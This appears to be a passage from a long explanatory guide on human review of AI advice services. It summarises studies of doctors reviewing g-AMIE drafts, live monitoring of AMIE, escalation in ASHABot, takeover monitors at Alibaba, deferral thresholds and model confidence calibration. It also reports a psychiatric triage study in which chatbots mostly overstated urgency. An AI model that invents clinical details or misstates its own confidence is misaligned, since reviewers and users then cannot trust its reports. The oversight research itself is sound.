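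Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation. This saving is an estimate, because the time for full consultations came from an earlier study rather than the new one. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians', probably because its notes were longer, and reading and editing them took considerable effort.

Readers can learn little about human clinicians' ordinary work from the comparison with them. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis while they take a history and to discuss it with the patient, but in the study they had to suppress that habit in a text chat without any training. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, make the same point. They also note that actors aren't real patients and that the 60 invented cases don't represent those seen in a clinic.

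### When the reviewer's edits made the advice worse

The unedited notes show roughly what would have happened without a reviewer. The reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases, worsened them in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and ten of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

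Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they couldn't ask the patient a quick question because their only alternative to sending the message was a full follow-up consultation. They may have edited for purposes that the evaluators didn't score, such as billing. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the result, since unusually good drafts have more room to get worse than to improve. Some edits only cut g-AMIE's long explanations of its diagnoses, which may have made the remaining list look less convincing.

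Differences in taste are a weaker explanation for the results on diagnosis than for those on note style, because the evaluators knew the correct answer to each case. The simplest explanation is that g-AMIE's first diagnosis was usually right, so the reviewers had more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Let *w* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. If all mistakes are equally harmful, review improves the advice only when

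*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *s*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones. If 20 drafts in 100 are wrong, the reviewer corrects 12 and spoils 4. If a better model gets only 5 in 100 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 3 and spoils nearly 5. A check that helped with the weaker model may therefore do harm with the better one.

The doctors' review still helped in some ways. From interviews and a reading of the edits, the researchers found that doctors consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up. Their edits also tended to improve follow-up plans, but generally made the recommended tests worse. Doctors often added advice to seek more urgent care, which could matter more than the order of the diagnoses. A doctor also took responsibility for each message, which some users want from a person.

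Vedadi and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what such a team could achieve, since trained reviewers with a better screen should do better. That may be right, but the study didn't test it, so a service shouldn't yet assume that approval improves good drafts. It could let reviewers change facts and follow-up freely but require a written reason for changing the main conclusion.

### A doctor watches every conversation

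Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later tried AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as things to discuss with their doctor. No one approved its messages before they were sent, so the researchers had a doctor watch every conversation live.

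The patient joined a video call and shared their screen. The supervising doctor then disappeared from the patient's view and read along. The doctor had to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

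When the chat ended, the supervisor came back on the call to correct any errors and answer questions. A different doctor received the conversation and a summary before the appointment.

The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, though that is too few to rule out rare dangers. They spoke up in three, either during the chat or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming. None of these problems met the rules for stopping, but a safety net is meant to catch emergencies the chatbot hasn't ruled out, so a service that counts only stopped conversations will miss much of what its monitors do.

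Live monitoring can also reveal that the user wants help with something other than the stated problem. The researchers had excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, but they missed two such cases because the reason recorded for the patient's appointment wasn't what the patient really wanted to discuss. The tenant who asks about rent may also want to discuss something else.

The obvious drawback is the extra staff time, because a doctor had to be present for the whole of each chat, in addition to the doctor at the appointment. Older patients often took a long time, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. The supervisors who gave interviews said they mostly just observed once the chat had started, but some patients had needed a lot of help logging in and sharing a screen. About 7% of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their device, even though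 the study had already excluded anyone without a computer.

The next doctor didn't always benefit from this effort. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, appointment doctors reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the chat or the summary. Research staff emailed the chat and summary separately from the clinic's records, and some doctors disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice.

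The study also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the appointment doctors. Other doctors rated both without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the appointment doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the appointment doctors could talk to the patient themselves and, in many cases, had read AMIE's list of diagnoses, while AMIE had only the chat.

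In both this study and the g-AMIE study, doctors added more to the practical arrangements than to the diagnosis, which gives some idea of where a reviewer's attention is best spent. An adviser reviewing the tenant's case might leave the advice to pay the rent first as it is and concentrate on whether the tenant can make six phone calls this week.

### Calling a person only when the software is stuck

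In rural India, a doctor can't be involved in every conversation. Nearly a million women work as ASHAs, community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training. They take their questions to nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and each look after several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions and involves the nurse-midwives only when it can't.

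ASHABot used GPT-4 and a collection of documents that doctors had selected. If it found an answer there, it sent the answer straight to the health worker. If not, it told her it had no answer and forwarded the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three had given relevant answers, it combined them, using a majority vote if they disagreed, and sent her the result. Doctors on the research team could then approve the answer for the collection, so that the chatbot could use it next time.

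The researchers had good reason to use a vote rather than rely on any one nurse-midwife, because the nurse-midwives had limited medical training themselves. But over 107 days, ASHABot forwarded 264 questions from 20 health workers to 15 nurse-midwives, who ignored most of the prompts and reached a consensus on only 19 questions, or 7%. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the health workers had usually found out some other way.

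An individual nurse-midwife took about 31 hours on average to respond, so dropping the vote would have shortened the delay but not solved the problem. The nurse-midwives were already overworked, the study didn't pay them, and some worried about being held responsible for their answers. A person was supposed to back up the software on every question it left unanswered, but in practice the health workers relied on the software.

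ASHABot's other weakness is that it referred questions to a person only when it couldn't answer them. In an earlier pilot, field staff checked its answers to 374 questions. It replied "I don't know" to 75 and gave wrong answers to nine. Under these rules, the 75 could go to a nurse-midwife, but no nurse-midwife would have seen the nine wrong answers, because they looked like any other answer. The researchers corrected some of the causes before the main study, but any service that relies on software to flag its own uncertainty will miss errors that the software presents as ordinary answers.

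Some cases need a person even though the software has an answer. One health worker told the researchers that she had mixed up the vaccines for two babies of different ages on a chaotic day. She asked ASHABot about it and stopped worrying when it replied that the babies could have the missed vaccines the next month. Whether or not that advice was right, a supervisor would probably have wanted to know. She said she could ask the chatbot anything, including questions she kept from nurse-midwives and doctors. That privacy made her willing to ask, but it also meant that nobody who could have checked on the children learned of the mistake.

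The researchers decided not to let the supervising nurse-midwives read all the questions and answers, partly to encourage honest questions and partly to spare the supervisors more work. Instead, the project team monitored the exchanges throughout the study, a form of audit that doesn't make each health worker feel that her supervisor is watching.

The Boston study used an audit too. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to read all the conversations and found no reason to change the procedure. A new service can take the same precaution with little work, because a flaw that affects many users will quite likely show up among the first few.

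### Comparing cost, delay and errors

The table compares the positions. The examples show what can happen in each one, but a different service could be much faster or slower.

| Position | Staff cost | Delay for the user | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval while the user waits (Caddy) | High: someone reads every draft | About 4 minutes | Wrong rules, missing exceptions | Facts left out of the question |
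| Asynchronous review (g-AMIE) | Medium to high: every case, but at a time that suits the reviewer | Until a reviewer is free | Invented details, impractical follow-up | Facts the intake didn't collect; the reviewer may also spoil good advice |
| Checking just after sending (Mo) | High: every message and the whole conversation | None for the answer, up to 15 minutes for the check | Bad advice that the user hasn't acted on yet | Harm from advice the user follows at once |
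| Live monitoring (AMIE in Boston) | Very high: one person for the whole conversation | None during the chat, but someone must be available | Immediate danger, confusion, a change of subject | Errors that take time or research to notice |
| Takeover by escalation (ASHABot) | Low to medium: only the cases passed on | None for most users, about 59 hours for the few who got a consensus | Questions the software can't answer | Confident wrong answers |
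| Audit afterwards | Low: a sample | None | Mistakes that affect many users | Harm already done, and rare errors outside the sample |

An invented example shows how much staff time each arrangement takes. Suppose a debt service has 200 conversations a day, each lasting ten minutes. Watching them all live takes over 33 hours. Approving a draft for each, at three minutes apiece, takes ten hours. Sending one conversation in ten to an adviser for 15 minutes takes five hours. Auditing ten conversations, at six minutes each, takes one hour.

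The service could instead combine positions. If it approves drafts only for the 30 conversations with the most at stake, passes 20 to an adviser and audits ten, it needs seven and a half hours. That is less time than approving every draft would take, and it leaves time for the adviser to talk to 20 people.

There are reasons besides cost to vary the reviewer's position with the stakes. Waiting for a reviewer is dangerous in an emergency but harmless for a question about next year's budget. Review also adds least where the software is already very reliable, and can even make the advice worse there. A reviewer who has to approve 200 answers, most of them trivial, will probably read the important ones less carefully too.

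One argument against having several layers is that each person may assume somebody else has done the checking. Layers can also share a blind spot. If a supervisor, a second supervisor and an auditor all read the same summary, none of them will notice a fact it leaves out. It is better to give them different views of the case. With Caddy, the supervisor knew the rules and the adviser knew the client. In Boston, one doctor saw the chat as it happened and another saw the patient.

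A new service should probably start with more checking than it expects to need and relax it for one type of question at a time. Alan first offered Mo to its own employees, then to a small share of its members, with specially trained doctors, and later to half of its members. The service should also be ready to tighten the checking again if the model, the law or the people using it change.

The debt service can immediately answer a question about how long it takes to clear a credit card, and audit such answers occasionally. A repayment plan can wait overnight for an adviser's approval, unless a payment is due before then. A user with a court hearing tomorrow needs an adviser now. A user who may be suicidal also needs one now, but with different training.

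The tenant's case needs more than one of these. At midnight, the software can give its cautious answer about the rent and collect the missing facts. Unless the reply about sleep suggests danger, an adviser can wait until morning to read the whole conversation, then ring the tenant before the rent is due.

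## Setting the rules for passing a case to a person

The tenant's case can wait until morning only if the software puts it in an adviser's queue overnight. Nobody is watching the conversation, so the decision to queue the case has to follow a rule that somebody wrote in advance.

Rules for passing a case to a person produce two kinds of mistake. A missed escalation is a case that needed a person but didn't reach one, and a false escalation is a case sent to a person that the software could have handled. A service can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other, so it has to decide how many of each to accept, and then find enough staff to handle the cases it escalates.

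### Six triggers and how they fail

**The user asks for a person.** Software easily recognises "let me talk to a human", and a language model should catch most indirect versions, such as "is anyone actually there?", but the handover often goes wrong. A chatbot that replies with a phone number leaves the user to start again elsewhere, yet the service may count this as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply only if it transfers the user, opens a ticket for a human specialist, promises that a person will get in touch, or links directly to a live chat. A phone number or a general help page doesn't count. Services should adopt something like this test, especially where users have a legal right to a person. Relying on users to ask still misses those who don't know the advice is wrong.

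**The topic is on a list.** A debt service might send every case about eviction or court papers to an adviser. Lists are easy to check, and they don't depend on the AI system's assessment of its own answer. But people in trouble often don't use the expected words. "A man is coming on Tuesday about the council tax" probably means bailiffs. The rule will also pick up people who don't need an adviser, such as a student writing an essay on eviction. The topic can change during a conversation, so the software should check it again after each message.

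**The stakes are high.** The software asks about amounts, deadlines and whether the user could undo a mistake, as in the earlier sorting procedure. Users may not know their deadline, and software can misjudge urgency even with the facts. A service can't assume it knows whether its own system tends to overstate or understate urgency, because studies have found errors in both directions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots judged 112 invented cases, and 97% of their errors overstated the urgency, though they still underrated 23 of 415 emergencies.

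**The system has low confidence in its answer.** The software can report a confidence level, or answer the same question several times to check whether the answers agree. Both methods miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Recording the reason for the doubt also helps. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, has the agent choose a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a decision beyond its authority. If most cases are marked "insufficient evidence" and concern one benefit, somebody should add the missing guidance.

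**Distress shows.** The signs discussed earlier are useful only if the detector responds to them consistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked when ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for a crisis line. In one case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood test results, which don't reduce the risk of suicide. Only four of the 14 versions of such cases ever produced the banner. A service should therefore test its detector with irrelevant facts mixed in, because real messages contain many of them.

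**The conversation goes in circles.** Software can count how often a user repeats a question, or how many messages have passed without a new fact. Either count needs several rounds, so the user may be fed up before the case is passed to a person. Some users will close the window first, and in the records this looks much the same as a satisfied user leaving.

### What happened when a person took over

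A large experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, suggests that the trigger for passing a case to a person affects how well the person does afterwards. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 customer service workers in August 2024. A randomly chosen 302 did their usual work and also supervised an AI system that handled routine chats. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

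Two monitors watched the AI's chats, one for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could handle and the other for frustration. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. The researchers matched each AI chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

| Why the worker took over | Share of AI chats | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers returning with the same problem within a week |
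|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a request beyond the AI | 44% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Monitor found frustration | 9% | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| Worker's own judgement | 12% | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer, but uncertain |
| No takeover | 35% | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |

The frustration monitor usually reacted late in the chat. Workers who then took over sent about nine messages on average, compared with ten after the other kinds of takeover. They were just as empathetic but did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought it was too late to fix these chats and so put in less effort.

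I would expect the comparison to exaggerate the damage, however. 

Customers in the frustration group became angry, whereas the matched customers only started out in a similar mood, and many of them probably never became angry. Alibaba also paid workers per chat, which gave them little reason to spend time on a difficult one. Still, the late alarms are a good reason to offer customers a person at the first sign of frustration. The last row of the table also shows that customers gave low ratings to many chats in which neither monitor found anything wrong.

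### A threshold for doubt

The rule "pass the case on if the system is unsure" needs a numerical threshold, which we can calculate with simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the AI system's chance of error on a case, *q* the person's chance of error, *C* the cost of an error and *h* the cost of the person's time.

If the software answers, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If a person answers, it is *q* × *C* + *h*. The person is the cheaper choice when

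*p* × *C* > *q* × *C* + *h*,

and dividing by *C* gives the rule: escalate when

*p* > *q* + *h*/*C*.

Suppose the person's time costs £15 per case and the person is wrong 5% of the time.

| Cost of an error | *h*/*C* | Escalate when the AI's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| £500 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| £5,000 | 0.003 | 0.053 |

If a mistake costs £50, paying a person to take the case is worthwhile only when the software would be wrong more than a third of the time, but this threshold drops to 8% if a mistake costs £500. It falls little further for more expensive mistakes, because it can never be lower than the person's own error rate.

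The threshold depends heavily on whose costs the service counts. If a wrong answer costs the user £5,000 but costs the firm only £50 in complaint handling, a firm that counts only its own costs will set the threshold at 0.35 when it should be 0.053.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs calibrated confidence, meaning that when the software puts its chance of error at 5%, it is wrong about 5% of the time. Suppose it reports 5% on a group of questions where an error costs £500, but is wrong on 12% of them. It keeps those questions at an expected cost of £60 each, when passing them on would have cost £40. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that consistently overstating or understating the chance of error raises the expected cost. The paper's version of the rule leaves out *q* because it treats the person's answer as correct by definition.

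That assumption is generous, because questions that are hard for software are often hard for people too. *q* may average 5% but reach 40% on the hardest cases. If the software is wrong on 35% of those, a service that applies the rule with the average *q* will send every £500 case among them to somebody who does worse. The service should estimate *q* separately for each kind of question. Where both the software's error rate and *q* are high, it should find a specialist or tell the user that the answer is uncertain.

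Some harms, such as losing a home, have no obvious price. For these, a service can work backwards from its threshold to the cost it implies. If it escalates housing cases at 6%, with the same *h* and *q*, it is treating an error as if it cost £1,500 (£15 divided by 0.01). Staff who find that figure far too low for an eviction can lower the threshold. When somebody's life may be at risk, a fixed rule is better than a price.

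### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule grew out of the "reject option", which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If a machine's confidence in a character was too low, it could leave the character unclassified for a fixed penalty. Current research still builds on this idea, and one method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reduces to Chow's rule under certain conditions.

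A fixed penalty for declining doesn't account for how good the person is at the particular case. In "learning to defer", researchers train a model to decide whether the software or the person should answer, using examples of where each goes wrong. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and the inclusion of human experts' decisions to Madras and colleagues.

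*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) penalizes the system for its own mistake if it answers, and applies a penalty that depends on the expert's answer if it defers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests that the penalty for deferring be a fixed amount plus a further penalty if the expert makes a mistake. The average penalty for deferring is then *q* × *C* + *h*, where *q* is the expert's error rate, *C* is the penalty for a mistake, and *h* is the fixed amount.

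Unlike a plain confidence threshold, the system can learn that people are good at one kind of question and poor at another. But training it requires the person's answers to many cases, including ones the software would normally handle itself, and expert answers are expensive. A small debt charity will probably do better with the simple rule and a rough estimate of *q* for each topic.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

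Some models can now estimate how likely their own answers are to be right about as well as a person can, but others do it so badly that their estimates are worse than having none. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

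The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing at 25% confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

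Newer models have since replaced these, but within each generation the larger model scored better than the smaller one. A service that picks a cheap model for its chatbot may therefore get one whose confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

Models' confidence ratings also tend to be least reliable where errors matter most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A threshold based on these ratings would send people the easy cases and leave some of the hard ones with the model. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

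A service can use its own records to correct some errors in a model's stated confidence. It can group past answers by stated confidence, check how many in each group were right, and use that rate in place of the stated one. This works when the stated confidence is 95% but should be 88%. It doesn't help when almost every answer is rated "high", because the groups don't separate good answers from bad ones.

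Rough confidence estimates can still be useful for ranking cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open problems in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. When a problem it resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A service whose advisers can take 50 cases a day could send them the 50 with the lowest confidence estimates without trusting the exact percentages. A model's internals may also be a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Using this signal requires access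 to the model's internals, which a service renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

Giving a model the odds isn't enough either, because models differ in how much risk they accept. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how likely a prediction was to be right and let them act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the prediction had about a 53% chance of being right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. It would be simpler to have the model estimate the odds and to set the threshold in ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time.

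### Why rare cases bring so many false alarms

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day and 50 of them need a person. Its detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The detector finds 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the other 9,950 conversations, which is 199. Reviewers therefore get 244 cases, fewer than one in five of them real. At ten minutes each, that is about 41 hours of work a day, 33 of them on false alarms.

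So few of the flags are real because the cases are rare, not because the detector is bad. In a crisis service where 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations needed a person, the same detector would produce 1,080 flags, and 83% would be real. A supplier's accuracy figures are therefore little help in predicting workload until the service knows how common such cases are among its own users.

Making the detector more sensitive may be worthwhile, but it takes much more staff time. If it caught 49 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, reviewers would need about 108 hours a day. Finding each of the four extra people would take roughly 17 hours of staff time. That much time is justified to prevent a suicide but not a late fee, so different triggers need different settings.

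False alarms also add up across triggers. Six independent triggers that each wrongly flag 2% of ordinary conversations will together flag about 11%, or more than 1,100 a day. If there is no sign of immediate danger, the software can reduce this number by asking the user a question before it calls anyone. A reviewer can also look at each case for one minute and pass on only those that need the full ten minutes. Both steps save time but can miss a real case.

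### Why a few more cases can mean a long wait

Imagine one reviewer who can clear six cases an hour. If five arrive each hour, there seems to be time to spare. But cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, so a queue forms whenever several come together. Under the standard assumptions for random arrivals and handling times, the average time from arrival to finish is

1 / (cases the reviewer can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour).

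With five cases arriving an hour, the delay is 1 hour. With 5.7, it is 3 hours and 20 minutes, so a 14% increase in workload more than triples the delay. At six an hour, the queue grows without limit.

These are long-run averages. A queue that carries its backlog overnight will eventually get that bad, but one that starts empty every morning won't in a single shift. At 5.7 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average to about 13 minutes. Each reviewer is then free more than half the time and can use that time to audit old conversations, so the arrangement is less wasteful than it might look to a manager.

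The escalation rule determines how many cases reach staff, so whoever sets it should check the staff rota first. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, makes this a design requirement and adds that escalation doesn't work if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action.

Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts, because people who give up call back. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied the call centre for food assistance in Missouri, where applicants had to complete an interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and many presumably rang again, lengthening the queue. At times, up to half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. A common staffing formula assumes that callers who hang up won't call back, so it underestimates the staff needed for a service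 people can't do without.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, would raise the threshold as the queue grows, because each extra case delays everyone behind it and a longer queue therefore makes a person's time more costly. In their model, the best policy passes on fewer cases when reviewers are busy and more when the AI becomes less reliable, but beyond a certain load no policy keeps the service both safe and stable. In the earlier example with a £500 error, raising *h* from £15 to £45 to reflect the delay moves the threshold from 0.08 to 0.14.

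Raising the threshold for passing cases to a person when the service is busy makes sense for moderate stakes, but it means a user's protection depends on when they ask. The service should exempt cases involving danger or an imminent deadline, and should record how often it raises the threshold. If it does so regularly at certain times, such as every Monday, it needs more staff at those times.

### What a good handover contains

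Handover covers what the reviewer and the user are told when a case passes to a person. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that the reviewer should get the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handover, so that the user doesn't have to start again. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), the commercial tools Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary, but none of these features tests whether the reviewer has understood the case.

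A reviewer with ten minutes needs a short note as well as the transcript. For the tenant, it might look like this (the details are invented):

- **Question:** Can I skip this month's rent to pay my credit cards? Rent is due on Friday.
- **Told so far:** Pay the rent first. No advice yet on the cards.
- **Known:** Two cards, both a month behind. Employer cut hours in October.
- **Not known:** Whether there are rent arrears, and whether the tenant has claimed any benefits.
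- **Reason for handover:** Recent loss of income.
- **Also mentioned:** Three weeks of poor sleep and nobody to talk to. Said no when asked about suicidal thoughts.
- **Contact:** Phone after 10 a.m. Don't leave a message at work.

The "not known" line is probably the most valuable because it shows the adviser what to ask first. The "told so far" line keeps the adviser from accidentally contradicting the software. Each line should link to its source in the conversation, because summarizing software can omit the important fact, as g-AMIE did with the abdominal pain.

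Somebody also has to accept the case. Under *CHAP*, a handover between people takes effect only when the receiver accepts it. Without that step, a case can sit in the inbox of an adviser who is on holiday while the system lists it as dealt with.

The user needs to know who will contact them, when and how, what that person will be able to read, and what to do in the meantime. "An adviser will ring you between 10 and 12 tomorrow and will have read this conversation. Please don't move the rent money before then" is much better than "Someone will be in touch shortly". The service should give a time it can keep, even if that means a later one.

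### When nobody is available

The software should check whether anyone is available before it offers to pass a case to a person. If nobody is, it needs a default that someone has already approved. *CHAP* lets an agent put a short question to a person and use a stated default if no answer comes in time. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as refused if no operator can respond while the action is still reversible.

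Refusal is a good default for a payment but can be a poor one for advice. A tenant who gets no answer at midnight still has to decide what to do with the money. For advice, the service should default to giving the most cautious answer it can justify, saying clearly that nobody has checked it, and booking a call. If the user has a court hearing at nine the next morning, a call at ten is too late, so the software should tell them to attend and give the details of a duty adviser at the court, if there is one.

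If someone is in immediate danger and no reviewer is on shift, the software should give crisis contacts and keep the conversation open. The service should also arrange for an outside crisis line to cover the hours it can't.

Unanswered cases should move up the queue as their deadlines approach. If no adviser has rung the tenant by noon, the case should go to a second adviser automatically, because the tenant can't know whether the first one is off sick.

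## Making the reviewer's check effective

When an adviser opens the tenant's case in the morning, the software's draft advice is next to the handover note. The adviser has to decide whether the draft is right. Experiments suggest that people are often bad at this but that there are some ways to improve.

### An experiment with benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test, which took place in Los Angeles with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for public benefits. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, but many cover a dozen or more programmes and can't be experts in all of them.

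Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. One question was whether a client could claim a deduction for travel to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and whether they have a disability. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors had found in real cases, and at least two specialists confirmed each answer.

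A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, but the researchers chose how many would be wrong, so each caseworker's chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time. The results therefore don't depend much on how good chatbots were in 2025.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
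|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's, and improving the chatbot further helped them very little. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers got only 65% right even when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct, compared with 22% for the control group.

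Over-reliance also lowered accuracy. On easy questions, accuracy was 75% in the control group but 30% when caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Many caseworkers must have accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly alone. Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Both problems probably arose because caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of the suggestions, whatever the chatbot's quality. The suggestions also saved almost no time, since the median question took 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

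### When the caseworker has the final say

For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare the effects of correct and wrong suggestions. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a correct suggestion and just under 20% with a wrong one.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 such questions and gets 90 right. The caseworker, who has the final say, gets 73% of those 90 right, or about 66. Of the ten questions where the chatbot is wrong, the caseworker gets about two right. The overall accuracy is

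0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.68.

With the chatbot's help, the caseworker is right 68% of the time, which is much better than the caseworker alone (38%) and much worse than the chatbot alone (90%). Out of 100 questions, the caseworker corrects two of the chatbot's ten wrong answers but gets 24 wrong that the chatbot got right. Even a perfect chatbot would only raise the caseworker's accuracy to 73%. On these figures, the caseworker with the chatbot's help would do better than the chatbot alone only if the chatbot were right less than about 43% of the time.

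The test differed from caseworkers' everyday work, so its results don't justify removing them from benefits offices. The 35 questions were ones on which a language model had produced a plausible wrong answer, and 20 of them were hard. Caseworkers said only about half of the questions in the test resembled everyday situations. The researchers also asked them not to use other tools, though at work they could open the policy manual, ring a colleague or ask the client another question.

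Multiple-choice questions may also overstate the software's accuracy. A real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, built by the company Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 76% of the open-ended versions. And the calculation counts only whether the final answer is right, so it leaves out the value of the caseworker discovering that the client has lost their job.

Another service should therefore expect different numbers. It may well see the same pattern, though, because other studies have found it too.

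### Doctors with an AI's recommendations on the screen

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, runs an online urgent-care clinic with software from K Health. The patient answers about 25 questions, and the software uses the answers and the patient's medical record to recommend a diagnosis, medicines, tests and referrals. A doctor then talks to the patient by video and makes the decisions. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compares the software's recommendations with the doctors' decisions in 461 visits from summer 2024.

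Other doctors rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the treating doctors' decisions. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions as potentially harmful, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%, and they scored the same in the rest.

K Health funded the study, and its employees rated the recommendations, knowing which came from the AI. The sample also left out 133 visits in which the software showed no recommendations because its confidence was too low. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and interpreted the results, but an independent, blinded comparison would be much more convincing.

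The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did. So it's unclear from the study whether doctors who didn't follow good advice had rejected it or never seen it. Before training reviewers to use advice better, a service should check that reviewers can see the advice without scrolling.

The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the doctors were better at adapting when new information came up during the call. Both gave optimal recommendations in 58.3% of visits, and at least one of them did in about 86%. Nobody chooses perfectly, but a reviewer who always chose the better recommendation would have beaten the AI by nine percentage points and the treating doctors by 19.

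### When a person and an AI together beat both

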